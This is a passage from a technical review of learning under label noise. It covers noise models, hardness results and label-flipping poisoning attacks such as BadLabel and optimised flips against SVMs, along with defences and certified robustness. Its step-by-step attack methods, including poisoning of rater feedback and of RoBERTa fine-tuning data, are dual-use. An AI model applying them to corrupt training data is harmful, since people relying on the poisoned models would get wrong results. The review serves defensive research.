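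A more realistic noise model can perform worse when data is scarce, because it has more to estimate. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) gives each annotator a single confusion matrix for all inputs. With small amounts of data, this outperformed existing methods whose matrices vary with the input, most clearly on LabelMe, an image dataset with labels from real annotators. The researchers suggest that the varying matrices may be too complex to learn from so few examples. Their method also learned from related tasks with entirely correct labels, which may explain part of its advantage.

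## What changes when the learner is restricted or the adversary cannot choose where to lie

When two classes don't overlap, label noise leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged as long as fewer than half the labels at each input are wrong. This helps a learner that can judge every input separately, but most learners pick one rule from a limited set and have to find it in a reasonable time. Either restriction can make them fail under noise that doesn't affect the Bayes classifier.

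The standard theory of such learners is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown rule from a known set determines every true label, and the inputs come from an unknown distribution. A learner succeeds if, for every such rule and distribution, its clean error is below a chosen $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is efficient if its running time is polynomial in $1/\alpha$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem. Because the rule fixes each true label, every clean posterior is 0 or 1.

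### What the noise source may choose

Theorists have added label noise to this model in several ways, which differ in how much they leave to chance.

| Noise model | What chance decides | What the noise source chooses | Highest local flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Which labels flip | Nothing | $\varepsilon$ |
| Bounded (Massart) noise | Which labels flip at each input | The flip rate at each input, up to $\varepsilon_{\max}$ | $\varepsilon_{\max}$ |
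| Malicious classification noise | Which labels the adversary may change | Whether to change each of them | $\varepsilon_{\max}$ |
| Agnostic setting | Nothing | Which labels to flip, up to a total share | 100% |

Random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, is uniform noise with two classes and a flip rate below one half. Bounded noise lets the rate vary between inputs but keeps it below a limit $\varepsilon_{\max}<\tfrac12$. Under malicious classification noise, a coin toss decides for each example whether an adversary may change the label, and the adversary can use earlier examples to decide whether to do so. An adversary who ignores earlier examples produces bounded noise, because flipping a fixed fraction of the labels it may change at each input gives that input a fixed flip rate.

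The agnostic setting has no coin toss. It doesn't assume that a true rule exists, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in its set. One case is data in which an adversary has flipped any labels they like, up to some share of the total.

### An adversary who has to wait for a chance

For empirical risk minimisation, malicious classification noise is not much worse than random noise. Diochnos presents a theorem by Robert Sloan that the number of examples sufficient under random noise at a given rate is also sufficient under malicious noise at that rate. The theorem assumes that the learner's set of rules is finite and contains the true one.

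The proof starts with a sample from the random process that is large enough for the learner to succeed. In such a sample, the true rule disagrees with fewer labels than any rule with a clean error of $\alpha$ or more. An adversary given the same opportunities can only flip the same labels or leave some of them correct. Each label left correct removes one disagreement from the true rule and at most one from any other, so the true rule's advantage can't shrink. Diochnos calls the name "malicious" a little paradoxical, since this noise generally produces fewer wrong labels than random noise at the same rate.

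The coin tosses limit the adversary by spreading its opportunities to flip labels over all inputs. No input's flip rate can exceed one half, so with enough data the majority label is correct for every input.

An adversary who can choose where to flip labels needs far fewer flips than one who cannot. Diochnos considers rules that label a string of bits only by how many ones it contains, so empirical risk minimisation takes a separate majority vote for each count. With 100 random bits, for example, about 4.4 percent of strings contain at least 59 ones. An adversary who flips just over half the labels for each of those counts, or about 2.2 percent of all labels, makes the learner wrong on every such string. More data doesn't help if the number of labels the adversary can flip grows with it.

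Diochnos shows that, in general, a budget slightly above $\alpha/2$ can push the clean error to $\alpha$ when the strings are long enough. He calls this catastrophic, which is accurate in that the learner misses its target accuracy. But each point of budget still adds only about two points of error, the same limit that applies to the noisy Bayes classifier.

Random opportunities protect the learner only if the adversary can't change the inputs. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that if the adversary may replace the whole example, no learner can guarantee a clean error below $\alpha$ once the rate of opportunities reaches $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 4.8 percent for a target of 5 percent. The adversary uses every opportunity to insert a wrongly labelled copy of one rare input, which makes both labels equally common there. This takes about twice as many changes as flipping labels, because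 an inserted example adds a wrong label without removing a correct one.

### When no available rule is perfect

Sloan's theorem no longer holds if the true rule is not among those the learner may use. Suppose a blood test gives a low result for 12 percent of people, a normal result for 78 percent and a high result for 10 percent, and that both low and high results mean disease. A learner that may use only one cut-off cannot classify all three groups correctly. Its best rule treats only low results as disease and errs on the 10 percent of people with high results, while the next best treats only high results as disease and errs on the 12 percent with low results.

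Suppose doctors now record a fifth of the people with low results as healthy. On these labels, the better rule has an error of 10 + 2.4 = 12.4 percent, while the worse one has an error of only 9.6 percent, because its predictions match the doctors' mistakes. Empirical risk minimisation therefore picks the worse rule. A learner without the restriction would still classify all three groups correctly, since four in five labels in the low group are right. Uniform noise of 20 percent would not have changed which rule is picked, because it preserves the order of the rules' errors.

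The restricted learner can't fit the groups separately, so errors in one group change its predictions for another. If the best available rule has clean error $R$, empirical risk minimisation with unlimited data chooses a rule with clean error at most $R/(1-2\varepsilon_{\max})$. This bound holds because the noise can shrink the measured penalty for a mistake to no less than $1-2\varepsilon_{\max}$ times its clean value. When $R=0$, the bound is zero, which agrees with Sloan's theorem.

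### Random noise and convex losses

Empirical risk minimisation, which means finding the rule with the fewest errors on the sample, can take too long. Diochnos gives the example of monotone conjunctions, rules that predict class 1 when every feature on some list is present. Choosing the list that makes the fewest errors on arbitrary labelled data is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. However, a different algorithm learns these rules efficiently under random noise, by using statistics from the whole sample to decide which features to drop. The hardness of empirical risk minimisation therefore doesn't prove that a class of rules is hard to learn.

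In practice, most learners minimise a convex loss instead of the number of errors because it is easier. Boosting methods such as AdaBoost do this when they combine many simple rules into a weighted vote. The loss is high when the vote goes strongly against the label and falls as the vote for the label grows.

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008 that random noise can make learning a weighted vote by minimising a convex loss fail. They restate the theorem in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021). For any flip rate between 0 and one half and any loss in a broad convex family, there are data on which minimising the loss under random noise gives no useful accuracy, even though a perfect weighted vote exists. The family includes the losses of AdaBoost and LogitBoost.

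A small example shows how uniform noise can do this. Logistic regression, which uses the same loss as LogitBoost, gives each input $x$ a score $wx+b$ and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. Suppose 20 percent of examples have $x=-1$ and belong to class 0, and the rest belong to class 1, half with $x=1$ and half with $x=10$. With clean labels, logistic regression separates the classes perfectly. With 10 percent uniform noise and unlimited data, it puts the boundary at about −1.3 and predicts class 1 for every example, an error of 20 percent.

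A line steep enough to separate −1 from 1 would give a very high score at 10. A tenth of the labels there are wrong, and the loss for a wrong label grows with the score, so the fit flattens the line. The scores at −1 and 1 become similar, and the classifier predicts the more common class at both.

Researchers disagree about what the theorem shows. *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) collects descriptions of it from later papers, including one that interprets it as showing that any method with a convex loss is unsuited to random label noise. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) says it isn't clear whether the weakness lies in the loss, the algorithm or their combination. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental evidence for BrownBoost, a boosting method with a non-convex loss.

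The broad reading is wrong, because some convex losses do work under random noise. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, describe one for halfspaces, the linear rules that predict class 1 when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. It works if no input lies too close to the true boundary. The weights have a limited size, and the learner knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$. A label that contradicts the prediction costs $1-\varepsilon$ times the size of the score, and a label that agrees earns back $\varepsilon$ times the size of the score. If a share $e(x)$ of the labels at $x$ contradict the prediction, the average cost there is

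$$\bigl(e(x)-\varepsilon\bigr)\,|\text{score}(x)|.$$

Under random noise, $e(x)=\varepsilon$ wherever the prediction is correct, so correct predictions have zero loss on average. Wrong ones have an average loss of $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the size of the score, so no rule can have a lower average loss than the true one. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't cover this loss, because it decreases without limit as the score in favor of the label grows, whereas the losses in their family level off.

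### Noise on distant inputs

The balance between correct and wrong predictions depends on every input having the same flip rate. Under bounded noise, the learner knows only the limit $\varepsilon_{\max}$. The reward for correct predictions at cleaner inputs then grows with the score, and at inputs far from the boundary it can outweigh mistakes near the boundary.

Ordinary losses have a related problem when the noise falls on distant inputs. Take logistic regression again, now with four equally common inputs. Those at −10 and −1 belong to class 0, and those at 1 and 10 belong to class 1. These are the results with unlimited data:

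| Wrong labels | Boundary | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 40% at every input | 0 | 100% |
| 10% at $x=10$ only | 0.4 | 100% |
| 20% at $x=10$ only | 1.2 | 75% |
| 40% at $x=10$ only | 3.0 | 75% |

Uniform noise does no harm here because the data are symmetric. When all the wrong labels are at 10, the fit flattens the line and shifts it to the right, which lowers the score at 10. Once about 18 percent of the labels at 10 are wrong, the boundary passes 1 and every example there is misclassified, even though its label is correct.

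Getting 20 percent of those labels wrong corrupts only 5 percent of all labels, yet accuracy falls by 25 points. The Bayes classifier could lose at most 10 points at that flip rate. In this case it loses none, and neither does empirical risk minimisation over the same cut-offs. The $2\varepsilon$ limit therefore doesn't cover a linear rule fitted with a convex loss, and a test with uniform noise can miss the problem completely.

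Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no choice of decreasing convex loss avoids this. For each one, there is a dataset in the unit disc on which the fitted rule has an error of at least

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{8\gamma},\,\frac12\right),$$

where $\gamma$, which must be below about 0.18, is the distance from the true boundary to the nearest input. With $\varepsilon_{\max}=10$ percent, the error is at least 25 percent for $\gamma=0.05$ and 50 percent for $\gamma=0.025$. For one group of losses, the dataset has a noisy input far from the true boundary and a clean input near it. (The text introducing this example puts the noise on the near input, but the equations put it on the far one.) For the remaining losses, which still give a sizeable reward for extra confidence in correct predictions, the construction needs no noise at all.

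### An efficient algorithm for halfspaces

By the 1990s, polynomial-time algorithms could learn halfspaces to any accuracy under random classification noise. But before 2019, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee an error of even 49 percent under bounded noise of at most 1 percent if the inputs could have any distribution. This was true even for disjunctions, which predict class 1 when at least one feature on a list is present.

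Diakonikolas and colleagues solved this problem by using their convex loss repeatedly. Although minimising it may give a poor rule overall, they proved that the rule is accurate at inputs far enough from its own boundary. The algorithm runs in rounds:

1. It minimises the loss on the examples that it hasn't yet classified, with the assumed flip rate set slightly above $\varepsilon_{\max}$.
2. It finds a distance from the resulting boundary beyond which the rule contradicts at most a share $\varepsilon_{\max}+\alpha$ of the labels.
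3. It fixes its predictions for the inputs beyond that distance, sets them aside and starts again on the rest.

The first step works because the true rule has a negative total loss, so the minimum must be negative too. A rule's total loss can be negative only if its error, weighted by distance from its boundary, is below the assumed flip rate. Such a rule must therefore have low error in some region far from its boundary. The rounds end when only a small share of inputs remains. The result is a list of linear rules, each for its own region, rather than a single halfspace. Later work found an efficient algorithm that returns a single halfspace.

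The guarantee is a noisy error of at most $\varepsilon_{\max}+\alpha$. Diakonikolas and colleagues translate this into a clean error of at most $2\varepsilon_{\max}+\alpha$. The clean error is also at most $(\varepsilon_{\max}+\alpha)/(1-\varepsilon_{\max})$, because a wrong prediction disagrees with the noisy label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_{\max}$. When $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 10 percent and $\alpha$ is small, this second bound is about 11 percent, while the first is about 20 percent.

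This guarantee is weak when the noise is concentrated. If the flip rate is 10 percent at one input in a hundred and zero elsewhere, the true halfspace has a noisy error of 0.1 percent, but the algorithm guarantees only that its error is at most about 10 percent. If computing time doesn't matter, a polynomial number of examples is enough to get within $\alpha$ of the best halfspace's noisy error.

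### Whether a faster learner could do better

Several results suggest that no efficient algorithm can close this gap for every distribution of inputs. The first results covered statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) showed that no efficient algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of $\varepsilon_{\max}$, even when the best halfspace has a tiny error. Later work raised the bound to $\varepsilon_{\max}$ itself. These results need no unproven assumption, but they apply only to statistical-query algorithms.

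Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the bound of a constant fraction of $\varepsilon_{\max}$ to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that Learning with Errors (LWE) is hard. The task in LWE is to distinguish many linear equations in a secret vector, each with a small random error, from equations with random answers. The proof converts the equations into labelled examples. If there is a secret, the labels follow a halfspace with bounded noise; otherwise they are almost unrelated to the inputs. An accurate learner could tell the two cases apart and so solve LWE.

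The assumption is that solving LWE with a secret of length $n$ takes longer than $2^{n^{1-\kappa}}$ for any fixed $\kappa>0$, so an algorithm that took $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps would refute it. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves LWE for some ranges of its parameters in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$. For large $n$, that is still slower than $2^{n^{0.99}}$, so it does not refute the assumption.

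It also holds despite the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, because none of the hardness results in this section assumed that hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it, Anthropic in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, which is more than $2^{n^{0.99}}$ for large $n$. It doesn't give fast algorithms for all NP problems, so the result on monotone conjunctions can still assume P ≠ NP. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, applies the same method to LWE. Even if its derivation is correct, the saving is again too small to matter here.

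Quantum algorithms have made more progress, but on a different version of the problem. In November 2026, Anthropic announced much faster quantum algorithms for certain structured lattice problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that they exploit algebraic structure that generic lattices lack. The hardness proof for bounded noise uses generic LWE, which *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as "apparently still standing".

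Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that they had both found weaknesses in other cryptography, but gave no details. They said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, two of which rely on a structured form of LWE. That is indirect evidence that generic LWE is safe too.

Learning is even harder in the agnostic setting. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amit Daniely that no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing, even when some halfspace labels almost every example correctly. The result assumes that no efficient algorithm can certify that random systems of XOR equations are far from solvable. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't refute this assumption, since they take much longer than polynomial time. Separate work from 2022 derives a similar result from the hardness of a lattice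 problem.

All these hardness results allow the worst possible distribution of inputs. The proof for bounded noise builds its inputs from carefully spaced Gaussians along a hidden direction, which ordinary data are unlikely to resemble. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) cites polynomial-time algorithms for bounded noise that can get as close as desired to the error of the best halfspace when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere.

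## Deliberately chosen label flips

The hardness results above rely on inputs arranged to defeat the learner. A real attacker usually can't control the inputs and can only choose which labels to change. For example, users whose reports train a spam filter can mark legitimate email as spam, and people whose ratings train a language model can rate its answers falsely.

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker may change at most $r$ of the $n$ training labels and tries to make the resulting classifier err as much as possible. Write $y'$ for the changed labels, $f_{y'}$ for the classifier the learner trains on them, and $L$ for the loss on a set $T$ of correctly labelled test cases. The attacker's problem is

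$$\max_{y'}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in T} L\bigl(y,f_{y'}(x)\bigr)\quad\text{where } f_{y'} \text{ minimises the training loss on } y' \text{ and } y' \text{ differs from } y \text{ in at most } r \text{ places.}$$

Choosing which labels to flip is a two-level optimisation problem, because the attacker's problem contains the learner's. To measure the harm from a set of flips, the attacker has to train a classifier on the data with those labels flipped.

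Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formulated the problem this way in 2012, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, and allowed some flips to count more than others toward the attacker's limit. They also tried to solve it exactly, but gave up after a month of computing on a 12-core workstation. There are more than $7\times10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Choosing flips one at a time based on the current classifier doesn't solve the problem either, because any flip may change the classifier.

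Attacking a single prediction is also hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who wants one test point to receive a particular class. They count the flips needed for some linear classifier to fit all the resulting training labels and give the test point that class. Deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips is enough is NP-complete. The proof turns a graph into a training set in which the attack with the fewest flips corresponds to the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. Finding that set is a classic hard problem.

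### Chosen and random flips against support vector machines

In 2011, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov attacked support vector machines (SVMs) with label flips chosen by a heuristic. They also proposed a correction that makes SVMs more tolerant of wrong labels, but it assumes that labels flip independently and with equal probability.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the two-level problem with an easier one. Their attack searches for labels that fit the original classifier badly and the new classifier well, so that training produces a classifier that performs badly on the original data. It first adds a copy of every training example with the opposite label, and gives each pair weights that add up to 1. It then trains an SVM on the weighted examples, shifts weight towards the labels that best meet the goal within the budget, and repeats. The process usually converges within ten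 rounds, after which the attack flips the labels whose opposite-label copies have the most weight. The attack takes about three seconds on 300 examples.

They compared the attack with random flips and with two simple rules. One flips the labels nearest the decision boundary first, as a careless labeller might, and the other flips the furthest ones first, as a malicious labeller might. In a two-dimensional example with 100 training points, 20 optimised flips raised the error of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel from 3.2 to 32.4 percent, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. The next table gives the average share of labels that each strategy had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing, for ten real datasets with two equally common classes and 200 training examples each.

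| Labels flipped | Linear SVM | SVM with Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42% | 27% |
| Nearest the boundary first | 71% | 63% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 28% | 17% |
| Optimised | 27% | 11% |

Flipping the labels nearest the boundary was less harmful than flipping labels at random. This agrees with Oyen and colleagues' finding that GapMax noise, which flips labels far from the boundary, is the most harmful. For linear SVMs, the optimisation did almost no more harm than flipping the furthest labels first, and it mattered only for the more flexible classifier.

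The small training sets make the Gaussian kernel look more vulnerable than it is. The optimised attack had to flip an average of 8 percent of the labels with 100 examples, but 13 percent with 300. Some of the classifiers were also weak to begin with. On one dataset of 200 examples, randomly flipping 6.6 percent of the labels was enough to reduce the SVM's accuracy to chance.

Xiao and colleagues treat an error of 50 percent as the worst outcome, because a user can reverse the answers of a classifier that errs more often and get useful predictions. On a few datasets, flipping the furthest labels first pushed the error of the Gaussian-kernel SVM above 50 percent, while the optimised attack kept it at 50 percent. By the formula above, the simple rule did more damage in those cases. The optimised attack was more damaging only if someone would notice the problem and reverse the predictions.

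### BadLabel

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, extended label flipping to deep networks with many classes and used it to test methods designed for noisy labels. Their attack avoids the two-level problem by ignoring how the learner will react. It takes networks trained on clean labels and looks for the wrong labels that those networks find least plausible. For a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the objective is to maximise

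$$\mathbb E_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(y'_i,f(x_i)\bigr)$$

while changing exactly a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Here $\ell$ is the training loss, and the average over classifiers $f$ is approximated by the successive states of one network during training.

The algorithm keeps a score $z_{ij}$ for every image $i$ and class $j$, which starts at 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. After each pass through the data, it subtracts a small multiple $\alpha$ of the gradient of the loss with respect to the label. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this gradient is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability, so the update is

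$$z_{ij}\;\leftarrow\; z_{ij}+\alpha\log p(j\mid x_i),$$

followed by a rescaling. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.90 for "cat", just under 0.10 for "dog" and 0.0001 for "truck". With $\alpha=0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues use, one pass lowers the three scores by 0.01, 0.23 and 0.92. After 120 passes, the algorithm ranks the images by their lowest score. It takes the share $\varepsilon$ at the bottom of the ranking and gives each image the label of its lowest-scoring class.

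The network gives some class a tiny probability only when it classifies an image with high confidence, so BadLabel tends to flip the labels of images far from the class boundaries. In Zhang and colleagues' three-class illustration, the wrong labels form clusters.

Those clusters defeat a common defence. Networks usually learn correct labels before wrong ones, so many methods treat a high loss early in training as a sign of a wrong label. DivideMix, for example, discards the labels of high-loss examples but keeps the images. Under BadLabel, the network learns the wrong labels first, probably because they are so consistent, even though a network trained on clean data gave them low probability.

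Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods for handling label noise. These are some of the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of labels wrong, each from the best point in training:

| Method | Uniform noise | Standard feature-dependent noise | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
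| SOP | 95.6% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| ProMix | 97.0% | 91.3% | 48.4% |

DivideMix improves on ordinary training by 15 points under uniform noise and by 7 under the standard feature-dependent noise, which puts most errors near class boundaries. It offers no improvement under BadLabel. Only four of the 11 methods beat ordinary training under BadLabel. ProMix, the best of the five methods in the table under the other two kinds of noise, does worst under BadLabel.

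Dependence on the input doesn't by itself explain the damage BadLabel does. At the end of ordinary training, when the network had fitted more of the wrong labels, accuracy was 64.8 percent under uniform noise, 74.1 percent under the standard feature-dependent noise, and 55.7 percent under BadLabel.

There were exceptions at the lowest flip rate, 20 percent. ProMix reached 95.0 percent on CIFAR-10, slightly more than under the standard feature-dependent noise (94.7), and the same was true on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, a method called RoG did better under BadLabel (70.6 percent) than under uniform noise (66.7). At a flip rate of 40 percent, RoG's accuracy was only two points lower under BadLabel than under uniform noise, but at a flip rate of 60 percent its accuracy under BadLabel fell to 26 percent.

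With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under BadLabel was 77, 59, 40 and 18 percent at flip rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. These values are close to $1-\varepsilon$, so accuracy fell by about one point for each percent of labels flipped. A network that reproduces its training noise would lose this much accuracy under any noise, but these networks lost much less under uniform noise. BadLabel seems to remove the protection that networks normally get from learning correct labels first.

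Some label noise can be worse than BadLabel for a learner that picks the most common label at each input. As shown earlier, flips concentrated on whole classes can lower such a learner's accuracy by about two points for each percent of labels changed, twice the drop BadLabel caused in these networks.

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence, Robust DivideMix. Early in training, it shifts every label slightly in the direction that raises its loss. The losses of wrong labels rise more than those of correct ones, which separates the two groups again. The defence reached 86.7 percent at a flip rate of 40 percent and 76.5 percent at 60. But the size of the shift has to suit the type of noise. With the setting that Zhang and colleagues chose for uniform noise, the defence reached only 70.3 percent on BadLabel at 40 percent. A user who doesn't know the type of noise in advance will probably do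 worse than the best figures.

### The runner-up or the least plausible class

BadLabel would relabel the cat as a truck, but an adversary following Oyen and colleagues' argument would relabel it as a dog, the runner-up class. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose.

For example, an ambiguous input might have clean posteriors of 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "truck", and an attacker might be able to change 20 percent of all labels at that input from "cat" to another class. If they all become "dog", the noisy posteriors are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The Bayes classifier for the noisy labels then predicts "dog", and its accuracy on clean labels at this input falls from 60 to 30 percent. If they all become "truck", the noisy posteriors are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the prediction is still "cat". But for a network that has learned the clean posteriors, a "truck" label has a loss of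 2.3 and a "dog" label only 1.2. BadLabel's objective therefore favours flips to "truck", even though they don't change the Bayes classifier's prediction at this input.

This conflict largely disappears for clear photographs, such as most of those in CIFAR-10, because every wrong class is an equally easy target. The experiments don't show how much the choice of class contributes to BadLabel's effect, because Zhang and colleagues compared BadLabel with other kinds of noise but not with a version that flips the same images to the runner-up class.

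A third view is that high-loss labels are poor targets. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that a defender can easily spot wrong labels far from the boundary and that SVMs tolerate such outliers. They expect more damage from flipping the support vectors, the training points that determine an SVM's boundary. Xiao and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this, since flipping the nearest labels first was the weakest strategy and flipping the furthest first was among the strongest. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an SVM also gives a lot of weight to points on the wrong side of the boundary, so the most influential support vectors aren't always the nearest points.

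"Most damaging" is therefore meaningful only for a specified learner and objective. Flipping labels to the runner-up class takes the least label noise to change the most probable class at one input. Flipping them to the least plausible class maximises the loss under a clean model, and this proved very effective against networks and against filters that rely on the loss. Neither rule solves the two-level problem for a deep network.

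### Recent attacks and defences

An attacker who can choose new flips at every step of training has an easier task. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied training in which many participants contribute data and a server averages the resulting updates. The attacker controls some of the examples in each round, can read the model's parameters, and can change a limited share of those examples' labels.

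The attack tries to make the next update point as far as possible from the honest one, rather than planning for the final model. In softmax regression, a linear classifier with several classes, each label contributes separately to the update. The attacker can therefore score every possible flip on its own and make the best ones, which is provably optimal for that single step. For each flip, the attacker picks the wrong class whose score at that input the honest update would lower most.

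On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones, including for a small neural network. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report substantial damage from altering as few as 5 percent of labels. For a fixed total number of flips, an attacker did more harm by choosing from a large share of the data than by flipping most labels in a small share. This fits the earlier point that randomly limiting which labels an adversary can flip reduces the damage it can do.

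The attack also worked when the server replaced the average with a median or discarded extreme values, two standard protections against malicious participants. The attacker's updates were on average between 0.04 and 3 percent larger than honest ones, so a filter based on size would probably miss them. But these attackers are unusually powerful because they see the current model in every round and can revise their flips, neither of which is possible for someone who corrupts a fixed dataset once.

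Bal and colleagues used chosen flips as a defence. Their method, FLORAL, trains an SVM in rounds. In each round, it finds the points with the most influence on the boundary, flips the labels of a random selection of them and updates the SVM on the result, so that the classifier learns not to depend too heavily on any single label. They tested it on film reviews from the IMDB website, after flipping the labels that most influenced RoBERTa, a language model:

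| Labels flipped | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Plain SVM on RoBERTa's features | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 86.4% |

FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 8.5 points at the highest flip rate, but the plain SVM alone provides nearly all of that gain. FLORAL adds more to the plain SVM on a small artificial dataset, where it reaches 80.1 percent with 25 percent of labels flipped, compared with 75.3 percent for the plain SVM.

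Cleaning the labels first can backfire. Gupta and colleagues corrected each label according to its nearest neighbours, then estimated how many flips an attacker would need to change a prediction. The estimate rose on only two of 15 datasets.

### Guarantees against any set of flips

A defence that survives known attacks may still fail against a better one. A robustness certificate rules this out for attacks up to a certain size. It guarantees that the prediction for a particular test point would have been the same if an attacker had changed any $r$ or fewer of the training labels. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test points for which the prediction is both correct and guaranteed to survive $r$ flips.

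Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such guarantees by adding random flips. Imagine flipping every training label independently with probability $q$, training a classifier, recording its prediction, and repeating this for all possible outcomes of the random flips. The smoothed classifier predicts whatever wins this vote. An attacker who changes a few labels beforehand only slightly changes the probabilities of the noisy training sets, so a large majority can't become a minority. With two classes and a share $p$ of the vote for the winner, the prediction is safe as long as

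$$r\;\le\;\frac{\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The formula gives these numbers of flips:

| Share of the vote | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.3$ | $q=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 11 | 48 |

More random noise makes the vote less sensitive to chosen flips, but it also makes the vote closer, so the best noise level $q$ depends on the data. A more precise calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

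Nobody could train a classifier for every possible set of noisy labels, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use least-squares classifiers, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them bound the vote mathematically without sampling. The features must come from a source that the attacker's labels can't influence, such as a network trained on other data or without labels.

One test of the defence used 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Without the defence, an attacker could change the prediction for more than 99 percent of test images by flipping at most 23 labels (1.3 percent) for each image. With the defence, 81.3 percent of test images were certified correct against any 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, half the test images were certified correct against 175 flips, or 0.35 percent of the labels.

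Another approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each flipped label affects only one classifier. If eight of ten vote for "cat" and two for "dog", an attacker has to change at least three votes, so the prediction is safe against any two flips. This guarantee assumes that a single flip can change a classifier's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic.

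Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many label flips each classifier can withstand, then find the fewest flips that could change enough votes to alter the ensemble's prediction. If changing each of the ten classifiers' votes took 40 flips, and three votes had to change, an attacker would need 120 flips and the guarantee would cover 119. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this information certified up to 26.5 percent more flips for the median test image than using 1,000 parts without it.

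Mohgaonkar and colleagues build on *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024), which solves the two-level problem exactly for wide neural networks. As a network gets wider, its training becomes equivalent to that of a kernel method such as an SVM. The 2024 paper uses this equivalence to replace the learner's training problem with equations that its solution must satisfy. That leaves a single optimisation, which standard software can solve for up to a few hundred labelled examples. The answer is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for very wide ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found conditions under which the calculation takes only polynomial time, which makes it practical for datasets the size of CIFAR-10.

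### How far apart certified and observed limits are

Certificates for CIFAR-10 protect against flips of only a fraction of a percent of the labels, yet a classifier trained in the ordinary way was still 77 percent accurate after BadLabel had flipped 20 percent of them. The two results involve different classifiers and different attacks. The certificates of Rosenfeld and colleagues allow the attacker to choose a different set of flips for every test image, while BadLabel must use one set for all of them. Even if an attacker can change almost any single prediction with 23 flips, the same 23 may not change many predictions at once.

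Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also certify whole test sets against one shared set of flips, using graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network using their connections. In a small social network, a single flip could halve one classifier's accuracy. On most of the architectures they tested, worst-case accuracy leveled off over a middle range of flip budgets.

Even for a single prediction by a linear classifier, the limits can be far apart. Gupta and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the number of flips by splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. For an upper bound, they trained a classifier on data that included many copies of the test point with the attacker's chosen label, then counted the original training labels it got wrong. These are the averages for four of their datasets:

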